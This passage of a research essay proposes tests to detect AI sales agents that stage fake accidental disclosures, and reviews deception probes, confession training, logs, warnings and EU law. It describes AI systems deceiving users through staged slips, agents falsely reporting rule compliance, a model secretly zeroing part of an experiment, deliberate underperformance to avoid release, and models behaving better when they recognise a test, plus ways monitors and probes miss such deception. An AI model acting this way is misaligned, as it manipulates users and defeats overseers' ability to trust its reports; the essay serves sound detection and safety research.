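Earlier experiments contain most of the parts of a test for feigned candour. Akbulut and colleagues assigned people at random, measured beliefs before and after, and debriefed everyone, though they took their final measurements in the same session. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, ran a randomised experiment with 233 people that included decisions about purchases. A test would still need to compare an open statement with an apparent slip that has the same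 content.

The earlier estimates of sample size assumed one measurement per person. If people are also asked beforehand, and their first and second answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first answer roughly halves the number of participants needed. But if a third of the participants don't return for the follow-up, the researchers must start with 50% more people than they need at the end.

Debriefing complicates the four-week follow-up. If the researchers reveal the trick on the first day, the follow-up will measure how well the debriefing worked. Waiting until the follow-up is over leaves participants with a belief the researchers planted for a month. This is easier to defend if the return rate is true, since participants are then wrong only about where the note came from. The researchers could also debrief a random half immediately and the other half after four weeks, which would show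 how long the bonus lasts and whether debriefing removes it.

Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the beliefs their models had induced, which is some evidence that debriefing can work. But debriefing someone about a true slip is subtler than correcting a false claim, because the information should still count. In the original example, the shopper should end up at 55 per cent, where an open statement would have left her. If she drops back to 50, the debriefing has made her ignore a correct figure.

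### The audience test

An effect test shows whether staged slips would work. The audience test checks whether a model produces them, by comparing what it discloses when it believes the target can see the channel with what it discloses when it believes the target cannot.

Suppose that an AI agent sells headphones and can post in a stockroom channel. The channel's description says that customers can open it from the help page in half of the runs and that only staff can open it in the other half, with everything else in the setup kept the same. The simulated shopper never mentions the channel, because a reaction would change the rest of the conversation and make the two sets of runs hard to compare. Evaluators count the runs in which the agent posts a message that seems meant for staff and contains a fact that would help the sale.

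In an invented result, this happens in 34 per cent of 200 runs when the agent believes the shopper can see the channel, and in 12 per cent of 200 when it doesn't. The difference is 22 percentage points, and its standard error is:

√(0.34 × 0.66 / 200 + 0.12 × 0.88 / 200) = 0.041

Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 8 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 14 to 30.

This interval is valid only if all 400 runs are independent, which they won't be if many of them reuse the same scenario. If each condition has its own 20 scenarios with ten runs each, and runs of the same scenario correlate at 0.2, the interval widens to about 9 to 35. Using the same scenarios in both conditions would recover some of the lost precision.

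Shi and colleagues recommend this general approach, in which evaluators vary whether deception would serve the model's apparent interests, and list several existing evaluations that do so. No published evaluation appears to vary whether the target of persuasion can see a supposedly private channel.

A result near zero wouldn't show whether the model was unable to stage slips or was able to but didn't. Evaluators could repeat the test with an explicit instruction to stage them. If the model then stages them well, inability can't explain the earlier result.

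### Comparing public and private messages

The closest existing model for the measurements comes from economics. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, had AI agents trade in about 3,500 small prediction markets. In each market, three traders each privately learned part of the answer to a question, such as whether a company would make a certain profit. At every turn, a trader wrote a private justification that only it could use in later turns. In half of the markets, it could also post a comment that everyone could read.

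Galanis compared the two kinds of message in three ways:

- **Shared vocabulary.** A score from 0 to 1 showed how far the two texts used the same words.
- **Length.** Private messages averaged 83.5 words and public ones 40.
- **Content.** A judge model, which knew what the trader had learned, decided whether the public comment revealed it, withheld it or stated the opposite.

The content measure is the most useful for an audience test because the experimenter hands out the facts and so knows what there is to disclose. But it would need another category, because under Galanis's scheme a true fact that a trader let slip on purpose would count as truthful revelation, the most honest of its three categories.

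The length measure is harder to interpret. Galanis treats the gap between private and public length as a sign that agents hoard information, but the prompt asked for a justification in private and a comment in public, and people also write more when asked to explain themselves. An audience test avoids this problem by using one channel and changing only who the agent thinks can read it.

Instructing agents to maximise their profit over the whole market, rather than consider only the current round, made no robust difference to any of the measures. Telling agents how earlier markets had turned out had a much larger effect, widening the length gap by about 15 words and making them more likely to withhold or lie. Most of the eight models in this analysis were small, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, so stronger models may respond more to strategic instructions.

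In one result, agents revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the final rounds of the three possible market lengths, but they seem to have been reacting to the round numbers mentioned in the prompt. Planning could also produce this pattern, because a trader with no more trades to make loses nothing by being honest. However, traders whose last turn came in round 4, 5, 7 or 8 became little or no more open, while revelation jumped in round 6 even when the market had three rounds left and that trader would trade again. A 22-point difference in an audience test could have an equally mundane cause, so a strategic explanation needs a second prediction that would be false if the cause were mundane.

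### The goal-reversal test

The goal-reversal test supplies that prediction by switching which side the agent is told to argue for. The agent receives a file of true facts about two pairs of headphones, A and B, with equally strong points for each. Its job is to sell A in half of the runs and B in the other half. If its apparent slips are honest carelessness, the pair they favour should not depend on which pair it is selling.

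Akbulut et al. and Costello et al. both assigned their models to opposite sides to compare the effects of open argument, so this part of the design is well established. Applying it to apparent slips is a proposal.

Genuine slips can also favour whichever product an agent is selling. An agent selling A spends its time reading and writing about A, so its genuine slips will tend to be about A too, and goal reversal alone would make it look guilty. The audience test alone would wrongly incriminate an agent that shares more product information whenever customers can read it, as a considerate employee might. Running every combination of goal and audience separates these cases. The table gives invented percentages of runs in which an apparent slip favours A.

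| Type of agent | Selling A, shopper can read | Selling A, staff only | Selling B, shopper can read | Selling B, staff only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Careless and absorbed in its own product | 20 | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| More informative when customers can read | 34 | 12 | 34 | 12 |
| Stages slips | 34 | 12 | 6 | 12 |

The number to calculate is how much the audience changes slips about A when the agent is selling A, minus how much it changes them when the agent is selling B. For the agent that stages slips this is:

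(34 − 12) − (6 − 12) = 28 points

With 200 runs in each cell, the 95 per cent interval is about 18 to 38. The figure for each of the other agents is zero.

An agent could be both absorbed in its product and more informative in front of customers. If its four percentages were 40, 20, 10 and 5, the calculation would give 15 points even though the agent had staged nothing. An audience doubles this agent's slips about A whichever product it is selling, whereas in the last row of the table, an audience nearly triples slips about A when they help the sale and halves them when they hurt it.

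The halving alone doesn't show feigned candour, since a loyal and honest employee would also avoid praising the rival product where customers could read it. But discretion can't explain the rise in helpful slips. The messages must also look like slips. An agent that knows the shopper can read the channel and greets her there is advertising, but it isn't pretending to talk to someone else.

If a model behaved like the agent in the last row, 22 of its 34 percentage points of helpful slips would depend on the audience, so about 65 per cent of its helpful slips would be staged. The tests can't identify which ones, because each staged slip might look the same as a genuine one. Classifying individual messages requires other evidence, such as logs, probes of the model's internal activity or a confession.

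### How the tests could mislead

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. Shi and colleagues cite research in which models acted more safely once they recognised an evaluation, an effect that grew with scale. In an audience test, this better behaviour would usually push both percentages towards zero and so hide staging.

It could also create a false alarm. A model trained on descriptions of safety tests may take a channel that "only staff can read" for a test, because such tests often include an unmonitored space. If the model became more cautious there, its slips would be rarer in the staff-only runs for a reason unrelated to the shopper. Evaluators could show the opening of each run to separate copies of the model and ask how likely the run is to be a test. If the answers differ between conditions, the wording needs revising. Building scenarios from real company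 records would also help.

Simulated people can evidently change a model's behaviour. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with synthetic ones, Gemini used manipulative cues more often, whether or not the prompt told it to manipulate. This is less of a risk in an audience test, because the shopper says nothing about the channel, but the rest of her conversation could still seem artificial. Simulated readers are a worse substitute in the effect test, which measures only the reader's response.

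Real participants also differ somewhat from real customers. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's advantage over expert persuaders in studies has not carried over outside them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers persuasion much less well understood than AI's abilities in cybersecurity or mathematics. Paid participants probably read everything on the screen, while a shopper with six tabs open might never notice the note. An experiment could therefore find a bonus that rarely matters in a shop. Participants may also be more suspicious than shoppers, because people who take many online studies know that researchers use deception.

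Judges can miss the tactic in a message they are reading, especially if they work from a list that omits it, as Wei and colleagues' auditor did. Adding "staged slip" to the list would help only a little, because a good one is designed to look genuine. Asking the judge simpler questions is safer, such as which fact the message contains, which product it favours, and whether it reads as if it were meant for someone else. The evidence of staging then comes from comparing hundreds of runs. The judge shouldn't see the agent's goal or the channel's description, because it might then find what it expects.

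An imperfect judge is tolerable if it makes the same mistakes in every condition. Suppose it misses 40 per cent of slips and never raises a false alarm. The rates of 34 and 12 per cent become about 20 and 7, and the difference shrinks from 22 points to 13, still clearly above zero. To measure how many slips a judge misses, evaluators would need messages that people have already labelled. Akbulut and colleagues did this for their eight cues, using 499 model responses, 5,401 crowd-worker annotations and experts' labels. A similar set for slips could mix real misdirected messages with ones that writers staged.

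### Deceiving participants

The audience and goal-reversal tests can run without human participants, but the effect test needs them and has to deceive them, because telling people that a slip might be staged would change what the test measures.

Akbulut and colleagues also relied on deception. They invented the supplements, the investment funds and the non-profit organisations that participants thought they were donating to, and they barred participants in the policy task from leaving the browser window so that nobody could look the organisations up. An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. Afterwards, participants watched a video, read an explanation and had to take a quiz to show they had understood it.

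The researchers kept the stakes low because they thought causing real harm in an experiment was indefensible. An effect test should do the same, but this limits what we can learn from it. If people rely on "I wasn't supposed to see this" mainly when little depends on the answer, low-stakes experiments will overstate the bonus for decisions about mortgages or medical treatment.

A retailer could get more realistic data by staging slips for its actual customers and comparing sales. It would need no cover story, and it might not think of the exercise as an experiment. But those customers would be spending their own money without having agreed to take part, and they would never be debriefed.

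## Checking a disclosure against model internals, confessions and logs

Behavioural tests can show that a model stages some of its slips, but an investigator may need to know whether it staged a particular one. Whaley's count of captured war plans suggests that the way a message arrived is a poor guide to whether it was staged. With an AI system, investigators may also be able to examine the model's internal activity, question it repeatedly and read a full record of what it did.

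### Why most alarms would be false

If staged slips are rare, most of the slips that even a good detector flags will be genuine. For example, if 100 of 10,000 apparent slips are staged, a detector that catches 90 per cent of staged slips and wrongly flags 5 per cent of genuine ones would flag 90 staged slips and 495 genuine ones. Only about 15 per cent of its flags would be correct.

An alarm like this justifies further investigation but not an accusation. Its reliability depends on how often the model stages slips. In the invented audience test described earlier, about 65 per cent of one agent's helpful slips were staged, so 97 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct for that agent. Investigators should therefore run the behavioural tests before judging any individual message.

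### How a deception probe works

As a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns these numbers into a score:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the activations at one layer of the model. Researchers fit the weights w and the constant b to activations from many examples they have labelled honest or deceptive, so that deceptive examples score higher. They also choose a threshold, often one at which the probe flags 1 per cent of harmless text.

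In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained a probe of this kind on factual statements paired with instructions to be honest or dishonest. They reported that it caught at least 96 per cent of deceptive responses while flagging 1 per cent of harmless ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving later found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold, and correcting it reduced the share of deceptive responses caught to 73.2 per cent (*Did you lie?*, 2026).

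Cooney and colleagues also tried the method on models they had trained to hide something, such as deliberately poor performance in mathematics. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers cleared, so guessing scores 50 per cent. The probe's median score was 85 per cent on models prompted to lie, but 52 per cent on the trained models. A newer probe, which reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?", scored 65 per cent. A model that had learned through RL to stage slips would probably be more like the trained models than the prompted ones.

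The strongest results come from Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*. They trained probes on 163,016 labelled transcripts, and the best probes read many layers and words at once. One of their test models, which resembles the headphones assistant, steered business customers who asked about computer chips towards a fictional supplier and denied doing so when asked. The probe caught 94 per cent of these denials while wrongly flagging 2 per cent of honest ones.

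Results for deception in more natural settings are weaker. *AgentDecept* (2026) applied a probe to one model's activations as that model processed transcripts of Gemini agents. The probe would score a transcript with falsification higher than one without about 98 per cent of the time. But it caught only 56.8 per cent of the falsified transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2 per cent of neutral turns, and 18.9 per cent at a threshold that flagged 1 per cent. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), a detector flagged 9 per cent of a small model's unprompted lies and 2 per cent of a larger model's. Many of those lies were subtle.

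The next table shows what these error rates would mean if 1 per cent of slips were staged and the rates carried over to staged slips. Nobody has tested whether they do.

| Detector | Staged slips caught | Genuine slips flagged | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| Goldowsky-Dill probe, corrected | 73.2% | 1% | 43% |
| Hollinsworth and colleagues, hidden supplier | 94% | 2% | 32% |
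| *AgentDecept*, looser threshold | 56.8% | 2% | 22% |
| *AgentDecept*, stricter threshold | 18.9% | 1% | 16% |

A stricter threshold doesn't always make alarms more trustworthy. In the last row, the stricter threshold halves the false alarms but also removes two thirds of the correct ones.

### When the content is true

Most of these probes are designed to detect false statements. Hollinsworth and colleagues define their target as a statement the model believes to be false, and say they do not aim to detect "misleading but true statements". The return rate in the stray note is correct, so a probe applied to that sentence may not flag it.

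The invented colleague and the apology are more promising targets for a probe. If the assistant tells the shopper that the note wasn't meant for her, it makes a false statement, and a probe might react to that even if it didn't react to the note. If the assistant never says this, an investigator could use a method from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who add a follow-up question to the transcript, such as "Did you respond truthfully?", supply the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compare the probe's scores. Adding "Did you mean that note for the stockroom?" would turn the false impression into a statement the probe can assess.

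Probing works only if the model represents the note as meant for the shopper. The model that favoured a fictional supplier did so only with business customers. It also denied having that goal when free users asked, and the probe flagged only 2 per cent of those denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model, in the role it plays for free users, may "believe" it has no such goal. An assistant that treats stray notes as an ordinary part of selling might similarly have no contrary belief for a probe to detect.

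Probes can also measure the wrong thing. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer sums in square brackets, then compared probe scores for a correct answer in the wrong brackets and a wrong answer in the right ones. Nearly all the earlier probes they tested rated the wrong answer as more truthful, apparently because they had learned to detect whether the model followed instructions, not whether it told the truth. This would be a serious weakness if a retailer had instructed its assistant to stage notes, because a probe could mistake the assistant's obedience for honesty. Their own probe, trained on examples in which the instructions demanded false answers, passed the bracket test. In the hidden-role study, most of the deception features stayed inactive while the model lied, which is another reason not to treat a low deception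 score as proof of honesty.

### Rewarding a model for confessing

An investigator can also ask the model whether it staged the note, but a model has little reason to admit this if training punishes the admission. In December 2025, OpenAI introduced a method meant to remove that problem. After finishing a task, the model writes a separate report on whether it did what it should have, and training rewards that report only for honesty. A model that cheated on the task keeps any reward it got by cheating and gets more for admitting it. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and compares it to an anonymous tip line on which culprits can turn themselves in.

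In one experiment, Barak and colleagues asked a model for letters with a set number of words in each sentence, and used a judge model that was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after sentences that didn't have 12 words. The judge got worse at spotting failures in the letters, but the model's confessions became nearly 100 per cent accurate, even though the same judge scored them. They think this is because an honest admission is easier to write than a convincing denial, and because a judge can check a specific admission more easily than it can find the fault on its own.

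Related methods also look promising. Lee, Chen and Korbak (2026), in *Training agents to self-report misbehavior*, trained agents to send an alert while they were misbehaving, without waiting to be asked. The share of attempts in which GPT-4.1 completed a hidden harmful task undetected fell from 56 to 6 per cent. In Li et al. (2026), *Spilling the Beans*, training models to admit factual errors also made them admit to hidden objectives. Questioning the trained models identified those objectives with an F1 score of 0.98 out of 1 (F1 combines the share of cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct). The original model lied when asked the same questions and scored 0.

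A staged slip is a harder test of confessions than a miscounted sentence, because everybody can already see that the assistant posted the note and only its motive is left to confess. Barak and colleagues' results are weaker on motives. In one evaluation, models had an incentive to answer questions wrongly on purpose, because a high score would stop their release. Their confessions seemed to get worse with training, mostly because of borderline cases in which the model admitted to wrong answers but not to avoiding a high score. An assistant could likewise admit to posting the note and leave out the reason. Lee and colleagues found that agents reported themselves less often when instructions described the hidden task as routine, and a retailer could easily describe staged notes as a friendly sales technique.

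### Can a confession be feigned candour?

An assistant that says "Sorry, that was careless of me" is confessing to carelessness, which supports the story that the note was an accident. A model could also admit to staging one harmless note so that people trust its denials about the others. OpenAI's method does not penalize a model for admitting a fault. This removes a reason to hide the fault, but it also makes the willingness to confess weak evidence of honesty in general.

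Unlike a denial, a confession can include details that the investigator didn't already know and can check, which make it harder to fake. Suppose the assistant says that it staged three other notes last week, and the investigator finds three notes in the records addressed to colleagues who don't exist. To fake this confession, the assistant would have to reveal real misconduct or alter records it may not control.

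Investigators could also measure how often a model's confessions are right by instructing it to stage slips in some test runs, causing real delivery faults in others, and then asking it about all of them. A model that admits to everything would wrongly confess to staging the real faults. False confessions are a practical concern, since Cooney and colleagues had to discard cases in which honest models confessed to lying. Even if a model's confessions were accurate in these tests, they might not be accurate for slips it learned to stage in training.

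### Looking for signs in the message

An investigator without access to the model has only the text to examine. In *AVCORP*, published in November, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that draws on theories of how people deceive. They used Avalon, a game in which two of five players secretly belong to an evil team, and listed 37 tactics. These include "weaponized candor" (using blunt truth to gain an advantage) and "truthful misdirection" (giving accurate details that distract from the relevant truth). The researchers gave language models tactics to follow when writing the players' remarks, and trained a small model to identify the evil players.

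The best version named both evil players in 18 of 25 new games, as many as Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 5.5. Choosing two of the other four players at random would succeed about one time in six. But this score measures how well it judged players over several rounds of talk, votes and results, not how well it would classify a single remark. Half of the candidates were evil, which also makes the problem far easier than finding one staged slip in a hundred. In 20 games between humans, the same version named exactly the right players only 35 per cent of the time.

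One of the 37 tactics is over-explaining, or adding excessive detail to seem genuine. Saad and colleagues assigned it only to honest players, so a detector trained on their games would, if anything, treat excess detail as a sign of honesty rather than of a staged slip. None of the 37 tactics involves pretending that a message was meant for someone else.

A more specific sign is detail that the supposed recipient wouldn't need. For example, a message to a stockroom worker might spell out which headphones customers send back, which the worker may already know but the shopper doesn't. This can only be a hint, because real colleagues also repeat things to each other and a careful writer would leave the extra detail out. Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* that a language model could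 reword deceptive statements so that a text classifier classified them as truthful.

A judge model may miss a staged slip even when its instructions cover misleading truths. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) instructs its judge that true statements can deceive if someone selects or frames them to create a false impression. It also tells the judge to report no deception unless the evidence clearly rules out an innocent explanation. This rule sensibly limits false alarms, but a staged slip is designed to look like an accident, so the evidence may not rule one out.

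### What the logs can establish

Logs are software records of an agent's drafts, its tool use, and who received each message and when. No published study seems to have used them to identify staged slips, but it is fairly clear what an investigator would look for. The entries below are invented.

| Record | Points to an accident | Points to staging |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | The assistant addressed the note to the stockroom, and a fault sent it to the shopper | The assistant addressed the note to the shopper |
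| Tool calls | The assistant was answering a colleague's stock query | The assistant checked whether customers could read the channel, then posted there |
| Drafts | The note went out as first written | The assistant added a colleague's name to what began as a sales message |
| Timing | The note followed a stock update | The assistant wrote the apology before the note appeared |

The recipient record is probably the most useful because it can distinguish a delivery fault from a choice by the model. If the assistant addressed the note correctly and the software misdirected it, the model very likely didn't stage the disclosure, unless it had information about the fault. If the assistant chose the wrong address, it may have made a mistake or staged one, and the other records matter more. Timing alone is weak evidence. If a note appears just as the shopper hesitates, her question may have prompted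 the assistant to look up the return rate, and Li's study of Moltbook shows how easily innocent causes can produce suspicious timing.

A draft in which the model plans the deception would come close to settling the matter. The absence of such a draft would show much less, since a model need not write down its reasons. An investigator who suspects the retailer would first read the retailer's instructions to the assistant. The retailer may also keep the logs, so it helps if the developer has a separate copy.

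An agent's account of its own work cannot replace these records. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), two models that had broken a rule falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 and 12 of 19 runs examined, while two others never did so. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agents faced tests that conflicted with their instructions. An estimated 83 per cent of reports from agents that didn't cheat mentioned the conflict, compared with 51 per cent of reports from agents that cheated. Anthropic describes a case in which Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly replaced part of an experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful, and admitted the substitution only when asked directly.

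Logs are also valuable because their errors are less likely to coincide with those of the other methods. The detector in the first example is 18 times as likely to flag a staged slip as a genuine one (0.9 divided by 0.05). One alarm raises the odds of staging from 1:99 to 18:99, the 15 per cent calculated earlier. A second alarm of the same strength would raise them to 324:99, or 77 per cent, but only if the two detectors make mistakes independently. A probe and a confession probably don't make mistakes independently, because both depend on how the model represents what it did. If the model doesn't represent the note as staged, both can miss the deception, but a delivery record would still show where the assistant sent the note.

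## What happens when people know that disclosures can be staged

A log can show where a note came from, but few shoppers will ever see one. Their main protection is knowing that such tricks exist. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn what persuaders want and which tactics they use, and how they draw on this knowledge to cope with persuasion. In this model, a tactic takes on a different meaning once someone recognises it. A shopper who knows that notes can be staged would see the return rate as something the assistant chose to show her rather than as an accidental disclosure, and she might think less of the retailer too.

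Knowing that disclosures can be staged helps people only if they recognise the tactic when it is used. The lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change* report that Campbell and Kirmani (2000) found that recognition depends on whether a motive comes easily to mind and whether people have attention to spare. An apparent slip keeps the motive out of mind, so a general awareness that sellers use tricks may not help much.

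### How much a warning helps

Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, combined 17 experimental comparisons in which researchers warned some people shortly beforehand that a message would challenge their views or try to persuade them. The warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than those who got the same message without a warning. But in seven comparisons with people who had received neither warning nor message, the warned people had still moved 0.21 standard deviations towards the message.

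This average combines very different results for different topics. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations on matters that affected people directly, such as a new exam at their own university, but by only 0.01 on less pressing topics. Warnings also had no clear effect when the experimenters distracted people before the message arrived. These results are discouraging for the headphones case, where little is at stake and the shopper may be distracted.

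Recent experiments with chatbots are more encouraging. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had language models try to change the political views of 3,208 Americans. Some participants first read a short notice explaining that such models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. The notice cut the average change in attitude by 48 per cent, but that figure depends on how the results are combined. People who saw no notice moved by about 8.4 points, and the average reduction was about 2.1 points, which is only a quarter of that, although the two averages weight the topics differently.

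The effect of a notice depends on what it contains. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy and had been instructed to hide its aim. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 when people saw no notice, and by 13.1 when they saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. When the notice also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3. The plain label added little information, since at least 98 per cent of every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

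*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) also found that authorship labels had no significant effect on how persuasive written policy messages were. Other results are mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labelled as AI-written, though people can call an argument weak and still shift their views towards its conclusion.

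A notice that quotes an assistant's instructions only exposes persuasion that somebody asked for. If reinforcement learning had taught the assistant to stage accidental disclosures, the tactic would not appear in its instructions, so even an accurate notice would omit it.

All of these studies concerned open persuasion. Nobody seems to have warned people about staged slips and then measured the credibility bonus, and a warning that halves persuasion need not halve the bonus. A warning could even increase the bonus, because a reader who has learned to distrust a chatbot's arguments may give more weight to text that doesn't look like an argument. In the earlier worked example, with 5 per cent of slips staged, if a warning lowered belief after an open assertion from 0.60 to 0.55 but left belief after a slip unchanged, the bonus would grow from 26 points to 31.

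A useful warning would therefore have to describe the tactic itself. An experiment could compare open statements with slips, with and without such a warning. It would need about 780 people in each of the four groups to detect a fall in the bonus from ten points to five, on the same assumptions as the earlier sample-size estimates.

People who spot a manipulation tactic may still misjudge whether the content is true. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 7,286 people, in which training helped participants identify emotional manipulation, but helped them tell true claims from false ones only when they were also reminded to think about accuracy. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) argues that learning of a chatbot's attempt to influence you doesn't tell you how to resist it. A warning about staged notes, like a debriefing, could therefore lead the shopper to ignore a correct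 figure.

### When people stop believing real disclosures

Readers can also be too suspicious. With the same invented figures, if only 5 per cent of slips are staged but a reader assumes that half are, the reader gives the claim a probability of 0.63 instead of 0.86. Four of the five genuine sets of war plans in Whaley's count met with this kind of disbelief.

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to a staged disclosure. Participants watched a video, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a deepfake in which software had replaced the actor's face with another man's. Participants rated the official's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

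| Warning before the video | Guilt rating, real video | Guilt rating, deepfake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.18 | 2.14 |
| Deepfakes exist | 1.49 | 0.73 |
| This video is a deepfake | 1.29 | 0.62 |

The general warning did not make people noticeably more likely to call either video a deepfake, but it did weaken their belief in the genuine confession. It weakened belief in the fake one about twice as much, so it may have helped people tell the two apart. With roughly 40 people in each group, though, that difference could be due to chance.

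Even after a specific warning that correctly told them the video was fake, 47 per cent of people still judged the official guilty because of it. Some may have treated the video as part of the story, since the whole case was fictional. In a study of 1,250 people, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*) also found that a specific warning only partly removed the effect of a fake witness's accusation.

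Outside the laboratory, people may judge a supposed leak mainly by whether it fits their politics. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examines reactions to an AI-generated recording that a news presenter shared in March 2024 as a conversation between Sudan's army chief and one of his deputies. Only 10.3 per cent of comments mentioned the use of AI. Most of the distrust came from people whose politics clashed with the story.

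The same habit could hide real faults in AI systems. One reasoning trace described earlier showed an agent working out how to conceal a broken rule. A user who had learned to dismiss alarming traces as staged might not have reported it. That would be understandable after Moltbook, where people staged much of the apparent plotting. An employee who leaked records of a model's dangerous behaviour would face a similar problem, because the company could reply that an AI had written them.

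### The liar's dividend

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught by real evidence can benefit by calling it fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the liar's dividend.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this in five experiments with 15,287 Americans (*The Liar’s Dividend*, 2024). Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which a politician had said something insensitive or embarrassing. Some then read a reply, invented by the researchers, in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In the two experiments that used both text and video, the reply raised support by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations after a written story, compared with saying nothing. In one of them, the share of people who opposed the politician fell from 44 per cent to between 32 and 34 per cent. The reply mostly failed to raise support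 when participants had watched the scandal on video.

Belief in the scandal did not consistently fall, so some participants may simply have liked a politician who fought back. The results for written stories are more relevant to AI systems, because most of the disclosures at issue are text, such as emails, chat logs and reasoning traces.

Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, did find a dividend for video. They showed 182 people, mostly students, real footage of an American politician slurring a speech. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the politician's leadership about 1.2 points higher after a false claim that the clip was a deepfake than after an apology. But apologising admits the fault, which may have lowered the ratings and caused part of the gap. Increased doubt about the video accounted for only about a sixth of the effect.

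Even without prompting, people sometimes suspect that real disclosures are fake. In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found that people often mistook authentic scandal videos for deepfakes when the politician belonged to their own party.

A claim that somebody planted the evidence can be useful even if nobody believes it. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) argues that defendants in international criminal trials may gain a procedural advantage from claiming this, whether or not the judges accept it. A retailer accused of staging notes could likewise say that the customer had forged her screenshots. The retailer would have a reason to try this, since a leak lowered trust in the minister in the Swiss experiment.

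### What each safeguard changes

| Measure | What it changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that training may shape a displayed trace | How much credit readers give the trace | Readers may dismiss a trace that shows a real fault |
| Mark who can see each channel | Whether the channel looks private | Slips through email and other unmarked routes |
| Keep records that outsiders can check | Whether anyone can establish how a message arose | People may act on the message before anyone checks |
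| Remove belief change from training rewards | Whether training favours the tactic | Staging on instruction, and rewards for sales |

A notice about traces could limit the damage to real warnings by explaining that a trace that describes breaking a rule is still a good reason to tell the developer, even though a trace that supports an answer is a poor reason to believe that answer.

Readers have to do less when channels are marked to show who can read them. If the stockroom channel is labeled as readable by customers, a note posted there no longer looks like something they saw by accident. However, the retailer controls the label, so someone else would have to check that it is accurate.

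Checkable records help the honest leaker as well as the person deceived by a staged disclosure, because they can show that a company's denial is false. Schiff and colleagues' work also suggests that fact-checking can eliminate the liar's dividend. To keep customers' conversations private, a retailer could send an outside body a digital fingerprint of its logs each day, a short code that would no longer match the logs if anyone edited them. An investigator could later use the code to check for tampering, and the outside body would never need to read the logs.

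Changing the training reward takes effect before any reader sees a message. A laboratory that rewards belief shifts directly can do this easily, but a retailer is more likely to reward sales, which depend partly on belief. If staged notes raised the chance of a purchase from 20 to 23 per cent, a statistician would need about 2,900 conversations with staged notes and as many without to detect the difference reliably. A large shop might have that many in a day, so training on sales could still strengthen the tactic, though more slowly than training on belief shifts.

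Records and rewards look more promising than notices, because neither depends on a distracted shopper being suspicious of the right message.

### What the rules cover

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only when the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

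The ban can apply even if the disclosed content is true, because it concerns the technique. The headphones note would probably count as deceptive, but a shopper who ends up with a decent pair has suffered no significant harm, so Article 5 very likely would not apply. It might apply if a staged slip with a true figure led someone to put their savings into an unsuitable fund. The ban covers a technique's effect as well as its objective, so it can apply even if nobody planned the harm.

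Customers' regret would be a poor guide to whether harm had occurred. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered some people towards sponsored products. When offered cash instead, these people kept their choices as often as people the chatbot had not tried to persuade.

Article 50 of the same Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, but an assistant could meet that requirement and still stage notes. The EU's older Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits staged notes better. Under the directive, a sales practice can be misleading even when the information is correct, if the presentation deceives consumers about matters such as the seller's motives and is likely to affect what they buy. The directive does not require significant harm, so the headphones note could well violate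 it.

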